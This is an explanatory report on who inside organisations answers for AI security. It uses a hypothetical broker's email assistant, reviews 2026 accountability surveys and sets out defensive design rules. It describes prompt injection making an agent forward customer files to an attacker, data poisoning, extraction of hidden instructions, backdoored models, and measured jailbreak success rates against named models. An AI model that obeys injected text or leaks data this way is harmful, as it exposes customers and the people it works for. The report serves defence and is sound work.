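# Who is responsible for AI security inside an organisation

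## What is AI security, and which decisions inside an organisation determine it?

AI security is the work of protecting AI systems, and whatever those systems can reach, from people who try to misuse, manipulate or steal from them. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), a voluntary set of requirements for organisations that build or run such systems, treats it as part of cyber security. Much of the ordinary work carries over, such as patching the servers an AI system runs on and controlling who logs in to them. *Principles for the security of machine learning*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes the algorithms and workflows the system uses to process information as a newer target alongside the traditional ones. Most current AI assistants run on a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce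 more text. Much of what follows in this report stems from the fact that such a model receives its instructions and the material it works on through the same channel.

Not every harmful failure is a security failure. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, leaves out flaws such as inaccuracy, which do damage without an adversary. An attack and an accident can look alike from outside. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), covers agents, which are AI systems that take actions through tools, such as sending messages or changing files. It gives two causes for a data breach. Attackers may exploit an agent to get private information, or the agent may fail to classify information as sensitive and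 disclose it with no attacker involved.

If an assistant mishandles one ordinary message in ten thousand, testing will show roughly that rate and the company can plan for it. But attackers look for a message that works and then send it as often as they like, so a low average error rate is a poor guide to the risk they pose.

A hypothetical insurance broker has 60,000 customers. Its claims staff spend much of the day reading email, so the company buys an assistant from a supplier that built it on another firm's language model. The assistant reads every message sent to the claims mailbox, so anyone who knows the address can give it text to read. It can also open customer files and send messages.

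### Four kinds of attack

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone writes text so that an AI system reading it treats it as instructions. It is direct when the attacker is the person using the system, such as a customer typing into a chatbot, and indirect when a third party plants the text in an email, document or web page that the system reads later. An indirect attacker needs no account or password, only influence over something the system will read, and the victim is often the legitimate user. Vassilev and colleagues describe how an attacker could make a model inside an email program forward chosen messages to an outside inbox, and how a malicious email could spread by making the model send similar emails to everyone in the user's contact list. Injected text can also make a system produce false summaries, hide certain sources or stop using some of its functions. Defences reduce the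 danger, but none gives full protection.

Attackers can tamper with the data a system learns from or looks things up in. In data poisoning, an attacker slips malicious material into a model's training data so that the finished model performs badly or misbehaves when a particular trigger appears. Few insurance brokers train their own models, but many companies connect a bought model to a store of reference documents, and anyone who can edit the store can then influence the answers. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which a single crafted document in such a store steered a system's answers. The broker's assistant looks up policy wordings in a shared folder that some eighty employees and contractors can change.

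*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work on AI systems in industry about how often outsiders get that kind of access. It found that the six most-studied attacks, including data poisoning, were all relevant to systems in use, but that researchers tend to assume the attacker can alter too much of the training data or query the model too many times. The survey bears more on firms that build models than on firms like the broker, because it excluded people who said they worked only with products such as ChatGPT, and prompt injection was not among the six attacks.

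Extraction means getting a system to reveal information that its owner did not intend to release, such as text from the training data, hidden instructions written by the supplier, or records the system has open while it answers. It can take little skill. In research that Vassilev and colleagues report, a small fixed set of queries recovered more than 60 per cent of the hidden instructions for certain combinations of model and dataset. They also note that users can sometimes get a system built to summarise database records to reproduce the rows word for word, simply by asking. They suggest that designers assume a model with access to sensitive data may leak it.

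A company can also buy a product that is already compromised. Like other software, AI systems rely on outside code, but they also rely on third-party models, datasets and add-on tools. An attacker who tampers with any of these can reach every organisation that uses it. The customer may be unable to repair the damage. Researchers have identified hidden triggers in ready-made models that survive further training by the buyer, including safety training. The broker therefore depends on the security of its supplier, the firm that made the underlying model and whoever wrote the connector to the customer database.

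A single incident can combine several of these. A hostile email to the claims mailbox would use prompt injection to attempt extraction. How far the attack gets depends on choices the company made months earlier.

### From the first idea to the shutdown

A deployment decision is any choice about whether to use an AI system, what data to use it on, what permissions to give it, and when to stop it. Job titles vary, and one person in a small firm may do several of these jobs, but the sequence is much the same everywhere.

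| Decision | Who usually takes it | What the broker did |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of use | The business owner, meaning the head of the department that wants the system, within limits that executives or the board set | The head of claims chose to automate replies to incoming email |
| Buy or build | Procurement, with legal staff on the contract | Procurement chose a supplier that the company already used |
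| Data and permissions | Product or IT staff, with the agreement of whoever controls the data | The product manager kept the supplier's standard settings: every customer file, any email address |
| Approval | An executive, after legal, compliance and security staff have given their views | The chief operating officer signed; legal had cleared the contract, and security had checked the supplier's certificates and the login arrangements |
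| Monitoring | The product team for performance, security for signs of attack | The product manager tracked response times and complaints |
| Shutdown | The business owner in the ordinary course, security or an executive in an emergency | Nobody settled who could switch it off |

The choice of use determines much of the risk before anyone looks at a product. IMDA, which revised its framework in May 2026, lists what makes an agent's failure more serious: access to sensitive data, access to outside systems, the power to change things as well as read them, and actions that are hard to undo. The head of claims' idea has all of these features. IMDA's list of what makes failure more likely includes exposure to untrusted material and an agent run by an outside party, and the broker has those too. IMDA adds that some tasks are better done by a fixed procedure without an agent. *Careful Adoption of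 Agentic AI Services* (NCSC-NZ, 2026), joint guidance issued in May 2026 by the cyber security agencies of Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, covers the same subject. A summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, *CISA and ASD's ACSC Publish Joint Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems*, highlights its advice to begin with lower-risk tasks.

The choice of which AI system to buy determines what the company can later see and control. IMDA advises buyers to ask whether the product logs the agent's actions and allows narrow access keys, and to write security and data protection duties into the contract. If a procurement officer leaves logging off the requirements, nobody can monitor the system properly afterwards. The UK government calls the company that installs a system the "system operator" and the company that creates or adapts it the "developer", and asks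 both to examine any outside provider before working with it. An AI laboratory that uses its own model internally has both roles, and also has to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft.

The UK government's rule for permissions is to grant a system only the access its function requires, and to assess the risk of that access. How a company applies such a rule depends on what it thinks could go wrong. Dayos, a business software firm whose case IMDA includes in its revised framework, put an agent in charge of its internal IT requests. It sorted the requests by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60 per cent of requests without an engineer, needs an engineer's approval for another 30 per cent, and does not touch the remainder, which includes changes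 to permissions. The scheme is careful, but it is designed around mistakes rather than attacks. Dayos automated password resets and access requests because they are fully reversible, but if a thief requested a reset, the thief may have used the account before anyone reverses it.

Approval involves a responsible person, who does the work, and an accountable person, who answers for the result and can approve or refuse. At the broker, the product manager was responsible for setting up the assistant and the chief operating officer was accountable for letting it go live. Some organisations use an approval gate, a point that a system cannot pass until a named person has seen set evidence and signed. That evidence might include the results of red teaming, in which testers attack the system with permission.

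No evidence can show that a risk is zero. The risk that remains after the chosen protections are in place is called residual risk, and the UK government warns operators that AI systems will keep a higher level of it despite their controls. Going ahead can still be reasonable. Risk acceptance is a named person's recorded decision to go ahead knowing the risk. Security specialists cannot make that decision on technical grounds alone. Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend any level of tolerable risk because it depends so heavily on the organisation and the use. The broker's chief operating officer signed a form, but she did not accept the risk of prompt injection in this sense, because nobody had presented that risk to her.

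An approval can also become outdated, because the supplier may replace the underlying model. The UK government advises developers to treat a major update as a new version and test it again. Its code also requires operators to log what the system and its users do, and recommends that they search the logs for anomalies and breaches. The broker needs these checks because its response times would still look excellent during an attack. When a system is retired, the UK government asks operators to involve whoever controls the data and to delete both data and configuration securely. IMDA advises companies to design, in advance, a way to take a malfunctioning agent offline.

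### One email, three sets of permissions

Suppose a criminal writes to the claims mailbox. The message looks like a query about a burst pipe, but it contains text telling the assistant to collect customer records and send them elsewhere. Suppose also that the injection works.

With the settings that the product manager kept, the assistant can open any of the 60,000 files and email any address. The possible loss is every file it can get through before somebody notices, including any bank details and medical reports they contain. It could also email customers from the broker's genuine address and ask them for money. Nobody can recall those emails, and IMDA gives external email as an example of an action that is hard to reverse.

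If the assistant can instead open only the file for the claim under discussion, and write only to addresses already in that file, the same email manipulates the same model just as successfully. But at most one customer's file can leave the company, and it can go only to people who already deal with that customer, so the criminal receives nothing by this route.

A stricter company would remove the assistant's ability to send replies and have it draft them for a claims handler to check. A handler checking the eightieth draft of the day could still miss a false summary or an altered account number. IMDA warns about this kind of fatigue, and about people's tendency to over-trust a system that has been reliable so far.

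These limits have to sit in the access controls. If the broker only told the assistant not to send customer files outside the company, that instruction would reach the model as text, just as the criminal's would. IMDA therefore prefers controls that make it impossible for the agent to use a tool, rather than prompts that tell it not to.

With narrow permissions, a person would have to add each new repairer's address, and a customer with two policies would take longer to serve. The head of claims can estimate these drawbacks better than anyone in the security team, but she did not have the information to estimate the harm that the wide settings might cause.

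In *Threat hunters think about AI risk differently*, McNamara describes the same division from the security side. He searches networks for intruders at U.S. Army Cyber Command, and he argues that governance staff ask whether a system behaves as intended under expected conditions, while people in his job ask how it behaves under attack. He thinks organisations should involve security staff in selecting and planning AI systems, not only after something has gone wrong. The piece is opinion and rests largely on his own experience, but the broker's case fits it well enough. The broker's security staff knew what a hostile email can do, but nobody asked them about the mailbox or the customer files. The people who made those decisions had no reason, in their ordinary work, to have heard of prompt injection.

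The usual proposal is to give such people threat awareness. They would learn which attacks a system faces, what those attacks require and how much harm they could do, but not how to carry them out. This might not have changed the broker's settings. The head of claims had a backlog to clear, and she might have understood the risk and accepted it.

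## Who answers for AI security today?

The broker's chief operating officer answered for the claims assistant because she signed the approval, but nobody at the company answered for keeping attackers out of it. Responsibility is just as unsettled at many real organisations. In surveys published in 2026, the office most often accountable for AI varies with the survey and the size of the company. It may be the chief information security officer (CISO), who runs the security function; the chief information officer (CIO), who runs internal technology; the chief AI officer, who leads an organisation's use or governance of AI; or executives at board level. No single office was accountable at half or more of the organisations in any of the surveys.

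AI governance and AI security are easy to confuse. Governance means deciding which uses of AI an organisation will allow and on what terms. It covers legal duties, accuracy, fairness and cost as well as attacks, while security covers only attacks. At the broker, governance would have included deciding whether a machine should answer people whose homes have just flooded, and security would have covered what a hostile email could make the machine do. Many of the largest companies seem to give the two jobs to different people.

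### Separate posts at large companies

The best evidence for that split comes from a report that IANS and Artico Search published on 20 October 2026. IANS sells security research and advice, and Artico is an executive search firm. They surveyed more than 1,400 CISOs and security staff in 2025 and 2026, but only CISOs answered the questions about AI. *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance* (Hinton, 2026) reports that 249 of these CISOs were at companies with revenue under $1 billion, 192 at companies between $1 billion and $10 billion, and 73 at larger ones.

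Infosecurity Magazine reported that 65 per cent of companies in the top band have a head of AI security. Only 18 per cent of these companies have a dedicated post, and the other 47 per cent have added the work to another leadership role. The position exists at 9 per cent of medium companies and 6 per cent of small ones.

At the largest companies, 7 per cent of the CISOs said they held primary accountability for AI governance themselves, about five of the 73 who answered. Another 22 per cent said a chief AI officer or head of AI held it, and 18 per cent said the CIO did. With so few answers, chance alone could move either of the last two figures by about nine points, so nobody can tell from this survey which office most often holds it.

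The share of respondents naming the CISO as responsible for AI security rises from 7 per cent at the largest companies to 11 per cent at medium ones and 26 per cent at small ones, a difference too large to put down to chance. The CISO is the most common answer at small companies, followed by the CIO at 20 per cent. At medium companies the CIO clearly leads, at 38 per cent. Smaller firms have fewer executives, which probably explains much of the difference. The 26 per cent excludes small companies without a CISO, because nobody from such a company could have answered.

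In organisations of every size, between 15 and 19 per cent of the CISOs told IANS that no single executive was accountable for AI governance (Infosecurity Magazine reports the lower figure as 14 per cent). Between 43 and 48 per cent said their organisation had no plans for a board committee on AI ethics or responsible AI, though an existing risk or audit committee may cover the subject.

### Other surveys, other answers

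PwC's *2027 Global Digital Trust Insights* (2026) is based on a much larger survey, of 3,934 business and technology leaders in 71 countries. It ran between May and July 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Botnets, adversarial attacks and data poisoning top leaders' AI threat list* (2026). The survey covered accountability for AI risk, which includes ordinary failures as well as attacks. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 29 per cent of respondents chose the CIO, the chief technology officer (CTO) or the technology function, 26 per cent a dedicated AI leader or AI function, and 17 per cent the CISO or cyber function. The Arabic-language newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat adds, in *الذكاء الاصطناعي يرفع مخاطر الأمن السيبراني... والشركات تختلف على من يتحمل المسؤولية*, that 11 per cent said accountability was unclear because several functions shared it.

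ISACA, which certifies security and technology professionals, published a poll of more than 3,400 security and digital professionals in March 2026. When asked who is accountable for AI applications, 28 per cent of respondents named board-level executives, 18 per cent the CIO or CTO, and 13 per cent the CISO, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Most Cybersecurity Staff Don't Know How Fast They Could Stop a Cyber-Attack*. One in five did not know.

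Only one of these surveys covered accountability for AI security specifically. Zeltser and Sounil Yu asked over 300 security professionals how their organisations secure AI, and published the results in September 2026 as the *AI Security Decisions Report*. Respondents most often named the CISO or central security leadership as primarily accountable for AI security decisions, but fewer than half did so. One in eight said several leaders shared accountability with no primary owner, and another one in eight said their organisation had not yet established who was accountable.

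| Survey | Who answered | Accountable for what | Answers | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IANS and Artico, companies of $10bn or more | 73 CISOs | AI governance | Chief AI officer or head of AI 22%, CIO 18%, CISO 7% | Hinton |
| IANS and Artico, $1bn to $10bn | 192 CISOs | AI governance | CIO 38%, CISO 11% | Hinton |
| IANS and Artico, under $1bn | 249 CISOs | AI governance | CISO 26%, CIO 20% | Hinton |
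| PwC, May to July 2026 | 3,934 business and technology leaders | AI risk | Technology function 29%, AI leader or function 26%, CISO or cyber function 17%, unclear because shared 11% | Infosecurity Magazine, Asharq Al-Awsat |
| ISACA, published March 2026 | Over 3,400 security and digital professionals | AI applications | Board-level executives 28%, don't know 20%, CIO or CTO 18%, CISO 13% | Infosecurity Magazine |
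| Zeltser and Yu, published September 2026 | Over 300 security professionals | AI security decisions | CISO or central security under 50%, shared with no primary owner about 12%, not established about 12% | Zeltser |

### Why the figures disagree

Much of the spread comes from what each survey asked, shown in the third column. CISOs lead when the question is about AI security decisions, and they come well down the list when it is about AI risk or AI applications. Security professionals don't seem to simply name their own department. IANS put its governance question only to CISOs, and at medium and large companies about nine in ten did not name themselves. They may have understated their role, since a CISO has little reason to volunteer to answer for systems that other people chose.

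*A Lack of AI Governance Leads to Additional Security Risks* (Sutherland, 2025) reports a survey from Acuvity, a company that sells AI security software, that does not fit the pattern. CIOs led AI security at 29 per cent of organisations, chief data officers at 17 per cent and infrastructure teams at 15 per cent, while CISOs came fourth at 14.5 per cent. Sutherland gives no sample size, and the person who "leads" the work might not be the one who answers for the result. The figures deserve little weight, but they are a reason not to assume that the security function owns AI security whenever a survey question is narrow enough.

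Survey counts of AI job titles can depend on who is asked. People Matters' *76% of firms now have a Chief AI Officer* (2026) describes an IBM survey in which 76 per cent of 2,000 chief executives reported having a chief AI officer, up from 26 per cent a year earlier. PwC surveyed security and risk leaders as well as chief executives, and its figure for dedicated AI roles was 33 per cent. IBM's respondents may have counted people who took on the title alongside an existing job, as most heads of AI security have. The 22 per cent in IANS's survey is compatible with either number, because a company can appoint a chief AI officer to spread the use of AI and leave governance with somebody else.

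It is also not certain what PwC asked. Infosecurity Magazine reports a split over where accountability "sits", which would describe how companies are organised now. Asharq Al-Awsat reports that respondents said where accountability *should* fall, which would make the percentages a measure of opinion. The 11 per cent who called accountability unclear because several functions share it seem to have been describing their own organisations, which supports Infosecurity Magazine's version. But if the Arabic wording is accurate, some CIOs may have answered "the CIO" because they wanted the responsibility, and the 29 per cent would overstate how many CIOs have it.

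The survey figures for organisations where nobody is in charge of AI security look similar but measure different things. About one CISO in six told IANS that no single executive is accountable, which is fairly good evidence that nobody holds the role, because a CISO would normally know. One in five of ISACA's respondents do not know who is accountable, but somebody may hold the role without the staff having heard of it. That still matters, because an analyst who notices something odd has to know whom to call. A third condition is shared accountability, in which several leaders each have a part and none can be sure that the final decision is theirs.

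The sponsors have an interest in the results. PwC sells advice on these problems, and Artico stands to gain when a company decides that it needs a head of AI security. In IANS (2026), a press release on how 113 CISOs view their leadership's grasp of AI risk, Artico's Steve Martano argues that most data on AI risk comes from vendors and so "inevitably reflects the supply side of the equation". He is right about software vendors, but Artico, as a recruiter, is also on the supply side. Commercial interest is more likely to affect the choice of question and headline than the percentages. Press accounts can also distort the results. Help Net Security reported that half of the security and technology executives in PwC's survey ranked attacks on AI systems among their *top five* gaps in preparedness, while Infosecurity Magazine reported that over half called them the *biggest* gap.

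All of these figures are also self-reported, and none of the accounts mentions checking them against organisation charts, contracts or incident records. They are reasonable evidence that responsibility is unsettled and that the CISO rarely governs AI at a large company, but they are too weak to rank offices precisely by how often they are responsible.

### Answering for what other people chose

Two-thirds of the CIOs and CTOs in an IBM survey said they were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control, and 70 per cent said that teams inside the company deployed technology faster than the IT department could monitor it. IBM surveyed 2,000 senior technology executives between January and April 2026, and Rallies' *IBM Study* summarises the results. IT-Online also reports from the survey that 80 per cent had a mandate from the chief executive to transform the business with AI, and that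 adoption was already outpacing governance at 77 per cent of organisations.

Technology chiefs have a reason to describe themselves this way, since it spares them some of the blame, and IBM sells tools for managing AI. Still, their account resembles what happened at the broker, where security staff became involved only at the approval stage.

The chief executive makes the final decision on major AI investments at 40 per cent of organisations, according to Verdantix's *Too Many Stakeholders Are Spoiling The AI Broth* (2026), which draws on interviews with 306 senior leaders responsible for corporate AI strategy. Verdantix adds that chief executives may lack the technical authority these decisions need, and that involving so many people risks weakening accountability. According to Deloitte, the CISO's work now extends to decisions that the CISO does not own, some of which belong to other technology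 executives and some to the business.

Department heads' ideas start many of these projects, but no respondent to PwC Ireland's 2026 survey, *Responsible AI*, named a business unit as the main owner of responsible AI, a broad term for using AI lawfully, fairly and safely. Data and AI teams held primary responsibility at 28 per cent of companies, a shared arrangement across functions at another 28 per cent, IT and engineering at 21 per cent, and legal or compliance staff at 12 per cent. Someone like the broker's head of claims, who chose the use, would therefore not have been the main owner at any company in the survey. Responsible AI is broader than security, so the finding applies to security only loosely.

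In its 2025 US survey of 310 business leaders on responsible AI, PwC described some organisations moving from shared committees towards clear lines of accountability. It found that committees helped to agree on scope and approval procedures early on, but became a bottleneck when every system had to pass through them. The shared arrangements that Zeltser and Yu found suggest that this move was far from complete in 2026.

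### Who can switch it off

Unclear accountability does the most harm when someone has to stop a system during an attack. In ISACA's poll, 56 per cent of respondents did not know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident, 32 per cent believed it could do so within an hour, and 7 per cent thought it would take longer. Only 12 per cent worked somewhere with a documented and regularly tested process for shutting down or overriding AI systems. If both questions went to the same people, at least a fifth of respondents believed their organisation could stop a system within an hour although it had no such process.

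Many of ISACA's respondents probably have no part in handling incidents, so a respondent's not knowing doesn't mean the organisation is unable, and a colleague may have the answer. The 12 per cent is more worrying, although it also depends on what each respondent happened to know.

An hour's delay in stopping an attack can matter a good deal. Suppose a criminal's email takes control of the broker's assistant and makes it open one customer file every five seconds. The assistant would open 720 files in an hour and all 60,000 in just under three and a half days. An attack that began at six on a Friday evening would finish before dawn on Tuesday. A claims handler who noticed something strange on Saturday would first have to find out whom to call. The product manager could presumably switch the assistant off, but nobody had given him that authority, and the head of claims might object to losing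 the assistant's replies during a weekend of storms.

The share of organisations with a formal, comprehensive AI policy rose from 28 per cent in 2025 to 38 per cent in 2026, according to ISACA. About three times as many have a policy as have a tested way to shut a system down. Day-to-day oversight is also patchy. Infosecurity Magazine reports that people must approve most AI actions beforehand at 36 per cent of respondents' organisations, review them afterwards at 26 per cent, and look only at flagged actions at 11 per cent. A fifth of respondents did not know what part people played. Forty-three per cent had high confidence that their organisation could investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to leadership or regulators, while just over a quarter had little or none.

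Only Zeltser and Yu offer evidence on whether organisations without clear accountability for AI security also lack protection. Respondents whose organisations had not established who was accountable were about twice as likely to report no dedicated control for any AI asset as those whose CISO was accountable. A dedicated control is one that an organisation sets up for a particular asset, such as a model or an agent's login. The comparison is suggestive but fragile, because the first group was one in eight of some 300 respondents, or about forty people, and a handful of different answers would noticeably change the ratio.

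The finding also does not show that naming an owner leads to controls. Zeltser reads it as a sign that many of these organisations have not yet made any deliberate decision about securing AI, which would explain why they lack both an owner and controls. Alternatively, the respondents who did not know of an owner may not have known about the controls either. Organisations without dedicated controls still have some protection, since respondents most often secured AI with the general-purpose security tools they already had.

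How much those tools cover depends on the system. The assets least likely to have dedicated controls were the parts that make agents work: the software connecting a model to its tools and data, the data that flows through an agent while it runs, and the credentials it acts with. Of these three, respondents most often named the data and the credentials when Zeltser and Yu asked what worried them most. At the broker, the data is the incoming emails and the credentials are the account that opens the customer files.

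## Why would procurement, product, compliance and executive staff need to know about attacks?

The broker's head of claims and product manager, rather than its security staff, controlled the emails the assistant read and the account it used to open customer files. Prompt injection has no complete fix, so some attacks will succeed. The harm they do depends on what the system may read, what data it can reach and what actions it can take. Product and purchasing staff decide those things when they choose a product and set it up, so they have to understand the attack or rely on someone who does.

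Some parts of this argument have better support than others. Researchers have repeatedly measured how often attacks succeed. The claim that permissions limit the harm hardly needs testing, because an assistant cannot leak a file it cannot open. The conclusion about what staff must know has been argued for rather than measured. Whether knowing about attacks changes their decisions is a separate question, which other experiments have studied.

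### Why there is no complete fix

Web developers have largely solved an older problem that looks similar, called SQL injection. A visitor types commands in SQL, the language programs use to query databases, into an ordinary field on a web page, and a badly written site runs them. Developers prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the visitor's text separate from the command so the database never runs the text as a command.

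David C, a technical director at the NCSC, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that language models receive instructions and outside material through one channel and do not themselves distinguish between them. Developers try to add that distinction by training the model to favour their instructions or by labelling the outside material. He compares the model to a deputy with real authority whom a stranger can confuse into using it. An ordinary program with this weakness can be repaired, but he thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever repair it in current language models.

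*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) makes a more general argument, which applies even to a model that can tell instructions from data. Suppose an email tells the broker that a customer has agreed to let her new solicitor see her file. She may have agreed, or a criminal may have written the email. If the assistant has no way to check, the words are the same in both cases, so it must release the file with the same probability, *p*. It obeys the criminal with probability *p* and turns away the genuine solicitor with probability 1 − *p*. The two error rates add up to one, so the broker can reduce one only by increasing the other.

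The argument depends on the assistant being unable to check. A phone call to the customer would separate the two cases, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept that they haven't proved such indistinguishable cases will always exist. Their proof does show that an email filter can't tell the two cases apart by reading the email more carefully. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave two of Meta's injection detectors 8,400 emails, half of which falsely claimed that the assistant had permission to act. The detectors scored 0.43 and 0.59, where guessing scores 0.5.

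The best evidence on the other side comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5, which it released in July 2026. Attacks on the model's browser agent succeeded in none of 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Without the additional safeguards, Anthropic put the success rate at 3.70 per cent, down from 31.5 per cent for the previous version, Opus 4.8. This is a large improvement. But if attacks could succeed in 2.3 per cent of such scenarios, a test of 129 would still find no successful attacks about one time in twenty. Anthropic was also testing its own model in its own browser software, so the broker can learn little from the results about an email assistant that another supplier built on another firm's model.

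Staff need to know about attacks as long as a buyer cannot assume that prompt injection never succeeds, even if it may one day be solved. If success rates fell so low that criminals stopped trying, permissions would matter much less, and so would knowing about them.

### What a 99 per cent filter leaves

Suppose the broker buys a filter that stops 99 per cent of hostile emails. If a criminal sends 100, and each has the same independent chance of getting through, the chance that the filter stops them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, so the chance that at least one gets through is about 63 per cent. With 500 emails, it is about 99 per cent. In general, if each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

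| Share of attempts the filter stops | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 40% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 99% | 1% | 10% | 63% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 39% |

Sending 500 emails costs almost nothing, and over a month they come to about seventeen a day, but they would leave traces. David C points out that attackers will probably have to refine their attempts, and that failed tool calls can reveal an attack early. Nobody at the broker was watching for failed calls.

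Real attempts are not independent, so the formula overstates what repetition achieves. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test of that older model by the security firm Gray Swan. A single strong attack worked 4.7 per cent of the time, ten attempts 33.6 per cent and 100 attempts 63 per cent. The formula predicts 38 per cent for ten attempts and 99 per cent for 100. Some scenarios probably resist however often the attacker tries.

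A filter's 99 per cent score can also be far too optimistic, because it covers only the attacks that somebody tested, and a criminal can write different ones. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian built an email assistant and tried to make it send replies that its user had not authorised. A fixed set of test emails succeeded in 0.67 per cent of cases. They then had a second language model write the emails and revise them after each failure, in three series of up to fifteen attempts, and it succeeded in 96.7 per cent of 150 scenarios. Forty-five independent attempts at the original rate would have succeeded in only about 26 per cent of scenarios. The model's first email worked 61.4 per cent of the time, so better writing mattered more than persistence. The model had an advantage that a real criminal might lack, because it could see the assistant's hidden instructions, and its goal of getting an unauthorised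 reply is easier than stealing a customer database.

The permissions the broker sets have a more predictable effect. With the wide settings, the assistant can open all 60,000 files, and even if a much better filter stops 99.9 per cent of attacks, there is a 39 per cent chance that at least one of 500 hostile emails takes it over. With the narrow settings, the assistant can open only one claim file at a time. Even if there were no filter and all 500 emails succeeded, they would expose at most 500 files, less than 1 per cent of the total, to people who already deal with those customers. The broker would still want a filter, because a successful attack could make the assistant tell a customer something false, but it would no longer rely on the filter to protect the whole customer list.

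### Two rules for people who are not specialists

Two published rules let managers apply this reasoning without knowing how to carry out an attack. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Simon Willison, who coined the term prompt injection, gives the simpler one. He warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to send information out. An agent with all three can read a criminal's instructions, collect the data and send it to the criminal. Removing any one of the three prevents that theft.

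Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's idea. Until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably, Meta says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- it can process untrustworthy input;
- it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change things or communicate with the outside.

If a task needs all three, the agent should not act without a person's approval or some other reliable check. Meta's last property is wider than Willison's because it includes changing things as well as sending data out. An assistant that read customers' emails and could cancel their policies, but could not send data out, would pass Willison's test and fail Meta's.

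The broker's assistant has all three properties. Meta shows how to remove each one from a similar email assistant, and the table applies Meta's options to the broker.

| What the broker removes | What the assistant then does | What the broker gives up | What a hostile email could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail from strangers | Handles only senders the broker has vetted | Automatic replies to new repairers, witnesses and solicitors | Very little, unless a criminal has taken over a vetted sender's mailbox |
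| Access to customer files | Acknowledges messages and lists the documents a claim needs | Answers about a particular claim | Send misleading emails from the broker's genuine address |
| Free use of email | Drafts replies for a handler, or writes only to addresses already in the file | Speed | Put a false statement into a draft or a reply |

A claims mailbox exists to receive mail from strangers, so vetting senders would defeat much of its purpose. The broker has to choose between giving up file access and giving up unrestricted use of email.

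David C recommends a related principle, which he takes from an exchange between Willison and another developer, Baibhav Bista. While a model processes input from a person, it should have no more privileges than that person. A stranger who writes to the broker has no right to open a customer's file, so the assistant shouldn't be able to open one while it handles the stranger's message. Once the broker has confirmed a customer's identity, she may see her own file, so the assistant may open that file and no other.

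The support for both rules is mainly logical, as neither Willison nor Meta offers figures showing that organisations which follow them suffer fewer breaches. Willison does list seventeen products, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to Microsoft 365 Copilot in June 2025, in which researchers demonstrated this kind of theft. The suppliers fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the route through which data could leave. These cases don't show how often criminals steal data this way, but they are good evidence that removing one property stops the theft in practice.

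Working out how many of the properties a system has is harder than it looks. Willison notes that an agent can pass data out by loading an image or by showing the user a link to click. A product manager who has switched off outgoing email might reasonably but wrongly believe that the assistant cannot communicate with anyone. He can apply the rule to a description of the system, but he needs an engineer to check the description.

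Meta also warns that a system that satisfies its rule can still fail, for instance because a user approves a warning without reading it. The rule does not cover an agent's ordinary mistakes or false information in its answers. OpenAI points out in *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security leaders, that by the time a person reviews an outgoing message for approval, the agent has already read the sensitive record and may have another permitted way to disclose it.

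### What each role needs to know

Procurement officers need to know that resistance to attack varies widely between products and between uses of the same product, and that no seller can honestly promise to stop prompt injection. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Gray Swan results in which attackers given fifteen attempts succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time against Opus 5, 20.0 per cent against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 43.9 per cent against GPT-5.6 Luna, a model from the same family as Sol. The setting can matter even more. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but when it operated a graphical interface, attackers had broken through by the 200th attempt in 57.1 per cent of cases, even with its safeguards on.

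The procurement officer can therefore ask suppliers how often attacks succeed in the setting where the company will use the product, after how many attempts and with which safeguards. The answer may change which supplier the company chooses. VentureBeat singled out Anthropic as unusual for publishing rates for each setting, so many suppliers will have no answer. In that case the officer can assume the rate is high and make the contract depend on being able to switch permissions off. OpenAI also advises asking suppliers for past security audits and for their analysis of how someone might attack the product. The evidence for asking is stronger for procurement than for the other three roles, because the tests measure the products that the officer is choosing between.

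The broker's product manager was responsible for most of the settings that mattered. He needed to know that anything the assistant reads may come from an attacker. He also needed to know the worst action the assistant could complete without approval from a person or a fixed rule, which OpenAI calls the maximum completed effect. The broker's assistant could email every customer file to a stranger. Knowing this might have led him to narrow its permissions or divide the work.

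*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes ways to divide an agent's work so that untrusted input it has read can't trigger any consequential action. The broker could have a model with no access to tools read each email and return only a claim type from a fixed list. Ordinary software would then use the claim type to put the email in a queue. A criminal could still get his email into the wrong queue, but he could do little else. The broker would lose the automatic replies, which were the reason the head of claims wanted the assistant. The product manager needs to know enough about these designs to ask an engineer whether one of them would work, though he doesn't need to know their names.

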